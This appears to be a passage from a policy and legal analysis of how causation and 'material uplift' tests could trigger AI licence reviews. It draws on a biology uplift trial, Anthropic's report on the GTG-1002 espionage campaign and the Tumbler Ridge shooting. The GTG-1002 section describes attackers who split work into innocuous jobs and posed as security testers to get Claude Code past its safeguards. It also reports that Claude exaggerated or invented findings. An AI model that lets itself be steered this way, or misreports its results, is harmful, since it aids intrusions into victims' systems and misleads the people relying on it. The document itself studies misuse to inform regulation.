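Hong and colleagues put the chance of any positive effect at 85.5%. The other chances in the table are calculated from the interval and are not results from the trial. They assume that the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common shape for ratios. The same curve gives a chance of any positive effect within one percentage point of the published figure.

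| If the true relative risk is above | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | AI helps novices at all |
| 1.18 | 70% | uplift exceeds the increase in risk that was enough in *Sienkiewicz* |
| 1.5 | 41% | at least half as many successes again |
| 2 | 13% | AI probably caused any given success |

The trial's interval can support different conclusions, depending on the size of effect in question and the degree of certainty required. A scientist who wants 95% certainty can say that the trial did not show an effect. A regulator who only needs uplift to be probable, and who counts a modest increase as material, can say that it did. A lawyer who has to prove that AI caused one particular success would probably lose.

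### How large a trial would have to be

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Forecasters also expected much higher completion rates than the trial found, at 12% without AI and 27% with it. The researchers calculate that, at the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

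The standard formula for planning such trials, which reproduces the trial's 75 people per group, also gives the size needed for a more conclusive result. The following estimates assume that 6.6% of people finish without AI, as in the trial, and that the researchers again want a 90% chance of a clear answer. If the true relative risk is 2, they would need about 350 people per group to detect an effect. If it is 1.4, they would need about 1,800 per group to show that AI helps at all, and about 1,600 to show that the relative risk is below 2. If it is 2.62, they would need about 2,200 per group to show that it exceeds 2.

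A trial that could tell "no effect", "some uplift" and "more likely than not" apart therefore needs about 3,600 to 4,400 people. The actual trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of the trial's organizers for METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do. At the same cost per person, a trial of 3,600 people would cost about $45 million, though a larger trial would spread some of its costs over more people.

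A trial needs fewer people, and so costs less, if it measures something that more of them achieve. Detecting the gap in cell culture would take only about 220 people in each group. But success at one early task falls far short of carrying out an attack, and the regulator would have to argue about how much that success matters.

The trial also took long enough that four frontier models came out while it was running. The METR post proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker written tests, which developers can repeat for each new model. It argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

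### Experts, newer models and real attacks

The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work, so it did not measure uplift for experts, which could be larger or smaller. Experts need less help, but they can also ask better questions and recognize wrong answers, which Hong and colleagues suspect many of their novices could not do. The METR post calls for pilot studies of experts now, but warns that these will be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

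In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In one task, the original analysis had found that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials chose correctly, yet only 12 succeeded, which suggested that poor lab technique was the obstacle. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four others had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who had both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models have also improved since the trial.

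That 41% probably overstates how well the average novice would do, since people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Still, the models often made the mistakes themselves, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of them and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Only a new laboratory trial can show whether they are right, but the 2025 result is now weak evidence that current models are harmless.

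The uplift on written tasks was already large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. Applying the formula to 4.16 gives 76%, but that is the share of correct answers attributable to AI, which is weak evidence about who could carry out an attack.

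The organizers also removed problems that a real attacker would face. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to join them into one project. This probably made success easier for both groups, but its effect on the ratio between them is unknown. An attacker might, however, have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI or better tools built around the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

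In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Under the formula, a relative risk of 5 gives an 80% probability that AI caused a given laboratory success, while a relative risk of 2 gives only a 50% probability that it caused a given outbreak. The forecasts are judgments with no track record to test them against, but they show how much weaker the case for AI as the cause can be for an outbreak than for a laboratory success.

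### What developers mean by "material"

Developers of frontier models publish safety frameworks that commit them to extra precautions once a model crosses a threshold. Many of these thresholds rely on uplift, but few specify how much is enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), all of them required "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and developers had to use judgment in applying those words.

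Much of that vagueness remains in the newer versions. The April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for "significant" harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and another for "severe" harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company does not explain how the two differ in practice.

Meta has changed the causal test in its framework. The earlier version had three tiers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Meta could release a model that gave no significant uplift toward a catastrophe, would hold back one that gave significant uplift, and would stop developing one that could "uniquely enable" the catastrophe, which is close to but-for cause. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* instead uses the test of whether a model would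 "substantially contribute", measured by the level of uplift. A licensing law could copy the earlier version's approach of reserving the harshest response for the strongest causal link.

The most exact definition comes from Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, most of whom work or used to work at Amazon. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans with or without an unreleased model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. Nobody carried out a plan. For uplift to count as material, the improvement on some measure has to meet two conditions:

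- it is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for making many comparisons
- it is at least 10% of the measure's whole range

Both must hold when the researchers compare people who had the model from the start with people who had only a search engine, and again when they compare the same people's plans before and after getting the model.

By this rule, the model gave material uplift in the radiological domain but not in biology, chemistry or the nuclear domain. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and reports that the model was below the thresholds when retested. The experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases and 69% of the chemistry cases. A reviewer who read those chats after an attack could easily conclude that the model had contributed a lot, although people without the model wrote plans of about the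 same quality.

The second condition is strict when success is rare because it measures an absolute difference. A rise from 1% to 10% would fall short even though success has become ten times as likely, while a rise from 50% to 60% would be large enough. In the Hong trial, AI would have had to raise completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to 16.6%, a relative risk of about 2.5, which is more than the but-for test requires. The 13.5-point gap in cell culture would have been large enough, but it was not statistically significant.

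Gupta and colleagues designed the rule for grading plans, where scores in the middle of the scale are common, and it may work well there. It would be a poor legal threshold for catastrophes, because any one person's chance of success is tiny and could multiply several times without reaching ten points.

The researchers also left out experts, partly because including already skilled people would inflate the measured effect. That reason is weak because a control group of equally skilled people without the model would remove the effect of prior skill. Their other reason is that safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. This describes the frameworks fairly, but a regulator need not consider only those people.

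Developers also disagree about the baseline for measuring uplift. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta compares a model with textbooks, the internet and existing AI. The FRONTIER Act excludes foundation models from its public-information baseline, so the same model could count as providing no uplift under Meta's framework but a good deal under the bill.

### Judging uplift in advance or after an event

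A trial like Hong's measures an average over many people. At the internet group's completion rate, about five of the 77 people with AI would have finished without it. Four did finish, but the trial cannot show whether any of them finished because of the model. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but nobody can observe how the same person would have done without the AI.

A regulator deciding before any harm has occurred wants to know the average uplift, because it does not know who will misuse the model and has to consider everyone who might. Even a small uplift can matter if many people could use it or if one success would kill thousands. The regulator also does not need the certainty that scientists ask for. Waiting for a statistically significant result would have meant ignoring an 85% chance that AI helped.

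The METR post argues that a few months of uncertainty may be tolerable with a hosted model, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. With an open-weight model, the trial has to come before release. The post also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows the need, because good ones take months.

After an event, investigators can study one person and that person's records to learn what the attacker already knew, what the model answered and whether the attacker followed the answer. The work of Rodriguez and colleagues is a small example of how records help, since the chats and notebooks changed the explanation for a result that had seemed settled from the totals.

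Reviewers can combine the trial evidence with the records of a particular case. Before anyone looks at the records, a relative risk of 1.4 means odds of 0.4 to 1 that the model made the difference, or a probability of 29%. If the logs show that the model corrected an error after the attacker's own searches had failed, and such logs are five times as common when a model makes the difference as when it does not, the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. If the logs show that the attacker ignored the model's advice, the probability falls close to zero. The factor of five is invented for this example, and experts in a real review would argue over it, but their argument would be about evidence from the case.

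Investigating a harm after it happens works for harms that are limited and leave records, but it is poorly suited to pandemics. It also requires logs of how the model was used, which the publisher of an open-weight model does not have.

### The tests applied to the trial

Nobody was harmed in the trial, so it could not trigger a review under the but-for or substantial-factor tests. The answers are more useful for a hypothetical attack in which a novice like those in the trial had help from a mid-2025 model.

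Under the but-for test, the trial's evidence alone would not be enough to open a review, because 29% is well short of more likely than not. Records of the attack could change that.

Under the loose reading of "substantial factor", the group averages hardly matter, because a review would open if the logs showed that the attacker had followed the model's instructions for an important step, even if a careful novice could have found the same instructions online.

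Under a material uplift standard, the regulator could open a review without an attack having occurred, and whether it did would depend on the threshold. The table suggests that the uplift in the trial was probably above 18%. A review would open if that is enough, but not under the rule of Gupta and colleagues. Because the trial tested models without their usual classifiers, a sensible first step in such a review would be to test the product that customers get.

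## The espionage campaign run through Claude in 2025

In September 2025, professional spies used Anthropic's Claude to break into real organizations. Unlike the volunteers in the biology trial, they meant harm. Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic had records of what they asked for and what the model did. The company named the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who abuse AI. The spies chose the victims themselves, so the case does not raise the separate problem of AI agents that attack without a malicious user.

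### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and expressed "high confidence" in that attribution in a shorter post the same day. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the technical steps of the break-ins.

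The attackers built software that split an operation into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each job looked ordinary on its own, and the attackers posed as a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Claude looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People picked the targets and approved the important steps, perhaps four to six times in each campaign. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

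Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained the attribution in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fit the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence he could not disclose.

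### Doubts about the figure of 80 to 90%

Anthropic based its estimate on the number and pace of requests and on patterns of activity. It did not say whether the figure is a share of hours, steps or requests. The figure also leaves out the attackers' software, which Klein said was built by people and was the hardest part of the operation. Anthropic's post first put the peak at thousands of requests per second, and a day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

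Security researchers doubted both how autonomous the attack was and how much that mattered. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why attackers could get the models to do what they wanted 90% of the time when other users could not. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new and complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check for an intrusion. Klein replied that the company had shared those privately. Some critics called the whole report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

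The accusation of invention is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and repeated the 80 to 90% figure under oath to Congress in December. Tentler's objection is stronger, and Anthropic's own account partly supports it. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The attackers also failed against most of their targets, and Ars Technica asked whether they would have done better with more traditional methods.

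The lack of novelty matters less in a license review than in news coverage, because none of the three tests requires a new kind of attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, made the more useful point that outsiders did not know which tasks the AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway. The reported percentage does not establish that baseline, because a model can do 90% of a job that people would soon have finished without it.

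### Later evidence

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, received the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many hacking techniques, but GTG-1002 differed in letting the model link the techniques together and act on the results.

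The study also helps to explain the sceptics' experience. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 did, and most people used it for preparation, such as writing malware. The score itself adds little, however, because up to 35 of its 100 points depend on how much the model and the chosen interface could help, and coding agents rate highest on that measure. According to the study, a person directed the final download of stolen data, whereas in November Anthropic had listed downloading among the steps the model took on its own in one intrusion.

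By September 2026, Anthropic was describing criminals, lone activists and other states' spies who worked the same way. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that free software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build. One group linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In many of these operations, people supervised rather than carrying out the work themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

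Outsiders received this report better. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, found that experts had largely applauded it and noted that it included indicators of compromise but no overall figures on misuse. Microsoft had separately described one of the methods in the Russian campaign. The newer cases make a high degree of automation in 2025 more believable, but they come mostly from the company whose estimate is in dispute, and no one can recalculate the 80 to 90% from them.

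### The replacement argument

Even if the estimate is right, Anthropic could tell a regulator that the spies would have used another company's model if Claude had not been available. Some evidence supports this replacement argument. Anthropic wrote in November that the case probably reflected how attackers use frontier models in general, although it could see only how they used Claude. Earlier that year, researchers at New York University had built similar software around a public version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Josh Brecheen, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, likewise said at the December hearing that attackers would find other ways to get the technology whatever safeguards American companies adopted (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

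Every developer can argue that the spies would otherwise have used a competitor's model. If they had used ChatGPT, OpenAI could have pointed to Claude. Each company would be right about its own model, so a regulator that applied the but-for test to one company at a time would never reopen a license.

In the earlier hypothetical, attackers succeed 2% of the time unaided and 3% of the time with a model. Suppose that three companies sell equally useful models and that 30 of 1,000 attackers succeed. If a regulator withdraws one model, its users switch to the others and 30 still succeed, so that model has a relative risk of 1 and no uplift. If the regulator withdraws all three, only 20 succeed. The three companies together account for ten successful attacks, but the test assigns none of them to any company. A company that was alone in the market would account for all ten until a rival released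 an equal model, and then for none, even though it had changed nothing.

The legal rule for two sufficient causes does not solve the problem because it covers forces that were both at work, like the two fires in Minnesota, and rival models played no part in GTG-1002's campaign. Ordinary moral judgment is clearer, since a getaway driver is still guilty even if the robbers knew another driver. But the replacement argument is stronger against a suspension, as it was in the Fable 5 case, if the spies could easily have moved to another model.

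It is uncertain how easily the hackers could have switched to another model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers have their own private models and that she would have expected them to use one. She suspected that the group wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. If so, the group could have carried out the theft with a Chinese model but could not have sent the message that way.

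Other evidence suggests that the available Chinese models were worse. The UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models of 2026 performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). If the same gap existed in September 2025, the best Chinese substitute would have performed like an American model released between February and May. Klein recalled that attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbots that March. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* similarly inferred from the behavior of later users with military links that they probably chose Claude because it was better or more convenient. Neither the capability gap nor this inference rules out a switch to another American model.

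### Three replies to the replacement argument

A regulator can keep a developer from using rivals' models as an excuse by comparing the attack with what the group could have done without any general-purpose AI, as the FRONTIER Act does for publicly available information. Anthropic used this baseline in September 2026, when it defined uplift as the harm caused with AI beyond what would occur without it. In the June dispute over Fable 5, it had instead compared its model with other models. Both comparisons are reasonable for their purposes, but a developer that can choose between them will choose the one that favors it, so the law should specify which applies.

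Under the no-AI baseline, nearly every serious attack in which a model did important work would lead to a review, unless the attackers were skilled enough to manage alone. The baseline will also become harder to use, because in ten years few hackers will ever have worked without AI. Hong and colleagues could still recruit people and block their access to AI tools, but any estimate of what future hackers could have done unaided will be a guess.

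Alternatively, the regulator can accept the replacement argument only when the developer names a rival's model that the attacker could have obtained at the time, that could have done the work, and whose safeguards would have allowed the requests. Investigators could check by running the logged requests on that model, provided that companies keep their retired versions. Reviews would then fall mostly on the leading developer, in the months before others catch up.

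Whether a company faces review can depend on the date the regulator uses to compare its model with others. Suppose a company releases a model in January, rivals match it in June, and an attack happens in September. The company escapes review if the regulator compares its model with those available in September, but not if it uses those available in January. January seems fairer for judging the decision to release the model, while September seems more useful for deciding whether a suspension would help. The regulator should also exclude the developer's own products, because otherwise a company could defend each release by pointing to an earlier one with weak safeguards. Anthropic's list in June included two other Claude models.

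The regulator can also treat the developers as a group and ask whether the attack would have happened if none of them had offered such a model. If not, it can review the company whose model the attacker used, or all of them. Reviewing all of them resembles the British asbestos cases, except that each employer there had exposed the victim to asbestos, while OpenAI and Google gave GTG-1002 nothing in this campaign. Punishing those two would be unfair, but imposing a new safeguard on every company at once would be reasonable, and would also stop attackers from switching to a company without it. This works only if the group includes every good substitute. If a Chinese model or a freely downloadable one would have served, the American developers can argue as a group that the attack would have happened without them.

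An invented example shows how much the choice changes a regulator's workload. In one year there are ten serious attacks, none of which would have been possible without AI, and each attacker uses a model from one of five companies. In six of the attacks, another company's model would have worked just as well.

| What the regulator does | Reviews opened |
|---|---|
| Accepts every claim that a rival's model would have served | 0 |
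| Requires a real substitute available at the time | 4 |
| Compares with no AI | 10 |
| Counts the five companies together and reviews the one whose model was used | 10 |
| Counts the five companies together and reviews all of them | 50 |

The no-AI baseline seems best for opening a review, because it doesn't require testing rival models. Comparing the model with substitutes is more useful later, when the regulator decides whether a suspension or a common rule would prevent the next attack.

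### Reviewing a developer that reports its own misuse

The public knows about Claude's part in this campaign because Anthropic disclosed it. The attackers relied mostly on common hacking tools, so the victims' investigators would probably have had little reason to suspect a particular AI model. No law required Anthropic to do so. California's reporting duty had not yet taken effect, and neither it nor the FRONTIER Act would clearly cover a spying campaign like this one.

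Thirteen days after the disclosure, Republican committee chairmen asked Anthropic to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Anthropic sent Graham, and it has since published a longer and more detailed report. So neither a hearing nor public ridicule stopped the company from disclosing more. This is weak evidence about license reviews, however, because no regulator could take away Anthropic's permission to operate over the campaign, and a reputation for catching spies is good for its business.

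If a regulator opened a full review after every disclosure and at no other time, the most careful developers would face the most reviews. Suppose that attackers run 20 campaigns through each of two companies' models. One company detects and reports 15. The other barely looks, and detects and reports three. The regulator opens 15 reviews of the first company and three of the second, even though the second is more dangerous. The second company's managers would also learn that the easiest way to avoid reviews is to look even less.

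A substantial-factor trigger would also encourage vaguer reports. Reporting "80 to 90 percent" would make a review very likely, so a company could instead write that its model had "assisted" the attackers. Outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise because they could not see the logs.

Exempting disclosed misuse from review altogether would go too far. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days banning accounts as it found them. It has not said when the first intrusion took place or whether any happened during those ten days. A regulator would want to know that, and how the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be security testers. Independent reviewers with access to the logs could also settle the dispute over whether Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, without publishing anything useful to attackers.

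Under a better rule, a company that reported misuse promptly and completely would face a short review, limited to whether the safeguards worked and what should change. The regulator could add conditions but could not suspend the license for the misuse the company had reported. It could still impose the full range of sanctions for hiding misuse, ignoring warnings or failing to make the agreed repairs. The DEA punished Masters on much the same principle.

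Congress has already used legal protection to encourage reporting. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies privacy and liability protection when they share data about cyber threats. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, defended the Act at the December hearing, a month before it was due to expire. Similar protection for AI developers would help most with minor cases that a regulator would never otherwise discover. For serious cases, a duty to report is safer than an incentive, since Anthropic chooses which cases to publish. But a company that does not monitor its users has nothing to report, so the duty needs some outside check, such as protection for employees who come forward.

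### The three tests applied

If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign would trigger a review under the loose reading of "substantial factor". It would probably do so even if Claude did only half the share of the work that the company estimated, because writing attack code and searching the stolen data is more than a trivial contribution. The attackers' use of their own software does not change this. Under the strict reading, the result would depend on whether the harm would have happened without Claude.

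The but-for test is much harder to apply. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. A well-funded state agency can find ten hackers, but it is unknown whether it would have assigned them to these targets. Suppose that five of the 30 attacks succeeded and that the same operators, working by hand, would have had time for only six targets. At the same success rate they would have broken into one, so the model accounts for four of the five intrusions, or 80%. But if they succeeded half the time by hand, they would have broken into three, and the model accounts for two of the five, or 40%. A regulator could not then find that the model probably caused any particular intrusion.

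The group might also have carried out the same thefts months later without Claude. Courts treat a person who hastens a death as having caused it, and a licensing law could likewise treat a model as having caused a theft it hastened. Without such a rule, and given the replacement argument, the but-for test would probably not lead to a review.

Under a material uplift standard, a review would open if the baseline is a world without AI, because the model let a few operators do the work of a larger team. The Hong trial tested beginners, so it could not have detected this kind of help to professionals, who could now do more of what they already knew how to do. If the baseline includes rival American models, the uplift may be close to zero, and no review would open. If the only alternatives are Chinese models, the uplift would probably be somewhere in between, and the regulator would have to test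 the models available in September 2025 to find out.

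## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the attacker's ChatGPT account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before taking her own life. The attack injured 27 other people. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of what she had written about gun violence.

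ChatGPT only talked to the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who did the killing herself, whereas the spies in the GTG-1002 campaign had Claude do most of the hacking. The case against OpenAI therefore rests partly on what ChatGPT said to her and partly on what the company's staff knew and did not tell the police.

### What OpenAI knew and did

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the fullest official description of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The company's policy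 was to report a conversation if reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (BetaKit, *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*).

The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching people who return after a ban for violent content, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

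O'Leary wrote that reviewers can now refer a user to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new rules. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town because the company had not referred the account.

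O'Leary dated some of this work to "several months ago", but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the new rules took effect (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). A regulator would want that date because, if OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the shooting, it could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned.

### What the plaintiffs allege

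OpenAI has acknowledged the ban, the decision not to call the police and the second account. No court has yet ruled on whether the plaintiffs' additional claims are true.

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the attacker's account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting Canadian police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They also allege that company leaders vetoed the recommendation to protect OpenAI's reputation, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported. Plaintiffs in one complaint claim that ChatGPT "deepened the Shooter's violent fixation" and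 pushed her toward the attack, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

Victims and their families filed seven suits in a federal court in California in April, and witnesses filed 30 more in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI leaving mediation. The province sued later that month. By November there were 41 suits, and OpenAI had asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss them all. It argues that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's conversations, that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. It has also asked to move the cases to British Columbia, and the judge will hear that request on December 17.

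On December 3 Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret and set their release for December 8, with limited redactions, including of instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation as a reason for secrecy, but neither the Royal Canadian Mounted Police nor the province had asked for the logs to be kept secret, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge called ChatGPT's responses to the attacker a central issue in the lawsuits. Her ruling covered only access to the record, not what caused the shooting. The police investigation is still open.

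### When a crime breaks the chain

The attacker's decision to kill is an intervening act. A deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation unless the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless, as with the copied hotel keys. American law also does not generally require anyone to control a stranger or warn the stranger's victims, but courts have made exceptions for people who knew that a particular person was dangerous.

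The leading American case on knowledge is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a woman. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns, or should learn, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The husband of one of the Tumbler Ridge victims relies on this duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

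OpenAI is right that it did not treat the attacker, and courts have been cautious about extending *Tarasoff*. But the court imposed that duty because the therapist could see a danger that the victim could not. OpenAI's reviewers may have been in the same position, depending partly on what the June 2025 messages contained.

The duty to warn is narrow even for people who know the criminal. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighborhood, without naming one. Within a day he killed a boy. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. OpenAI points out that none of the attacker's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That is a strong defense to any claim that it should have warned the school. The police could have visited the attacker without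 knowing of a target, but the parents in *Thompson* lost even though they also complained that the county had not told the police.

If the cases move to British Columbia, the plaintiffs will have to deal with the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018). Two teenagers took an unlocked car with the keys inside from a garage and crashed it, leaving the passenger with a serious brain injury. The Court accepted that the garage could have foreseen a theft, but held that the evidence did not show it should have foreseen a thief driving unsafely and hurting someone. The garage therefore owed the passenger no duty of care.

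A New Hampshire case, *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), favors the plaintiffs. An information broker sold a man the address of a woman's workplace, and he went there and killed her. The state's supreme court held that sellers of such information owe a duty of care to the people it is about, even if they don't know what the buyer intends, because stalking is a foreseeable use of it.

### Why foreseeability fits AI badly

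The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can always foresee that some user will be violent, but almost never which one. The result in court therefore depends on whether the judge describes the harm broadly, as violence by a user, or narrowly, as this user's attack on this school. Garages have the same problem, as *Rankin* shows, but it is worse for a product that people use for almost everything.

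A model also writes its replies without anyone at the company choosing them. A magazine editor can read an article before printing it, but engineers cannot predict what a model will say in a conversation of thousands of messages. OpenAI uses a version of this argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the attacker planned. A company can also escape the test by never reading its users' messages.

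These objections are much weaker once employees have read a particular user's messages. The company then knows about a specific person, and the harm no longer has to be described broadly to count as foreseeable. Predicting what that person will do is still difficult. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts for violent talk in a year, and 10 of those users will go on to attack someone. The reviewers refer 8 of the 10 to the police, along with 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500 people. Only about 1.6% of the 508 or so people referred are future attackers.

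Negligence law does not require harm to be probable, however. A 1.6% chance of a killing can justify an easy precaution, and a referral is easy for the company. The burden is greater for the 500 harmless people whose private conversations reach the police, so simply reporting everyone is not the answer. In response to the shooting, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) called for companies to be more open about their policies instead.

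### How people assign cause

Judges often treat cause as partly a matter of common sense, and the loose reading of "substantial factor" depends on what a reasonable person would call a cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested people's intuitions about cause in five online experiments with British and American participants, about 50 in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others.

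Participants read a fictional story in which an AI system or a person hacked hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the outcome would have been without that party. The table gives average causal ratings from the last four experiments. Each row comes from a different group of participants.

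| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the theft | 82 | 62 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses theft | 51 | 80 | not in story |
| AI orders the theft, user carries it out | 84 | 56 | not in story |
| User orders the theft, developer knew the AI could do this | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| AI chooses theft, developer skipped safety tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| User orders the theft, AI has two parts | 89 | model 52, agent software 57 | not in story |
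| AI chooses theft, AI has two parts | 25 | model 69, agent software 78 | not in story |

When the user ordered the theft, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out. The effect size was 0.52, meaning the average gap between the two ratings was about half as large as the typical variation in that gap from person to person. When the AI chose the crime, it got the higher rating, with an effect size of 0.69. The AI's role in Tumbler Ridge was closest to that in the third row, although the plaintiffs do not claim that ChatGPT ordered an attack. Even when the AI explicitly demanded the crime, participants rated the person who committed it as much more of a cause than the AI.

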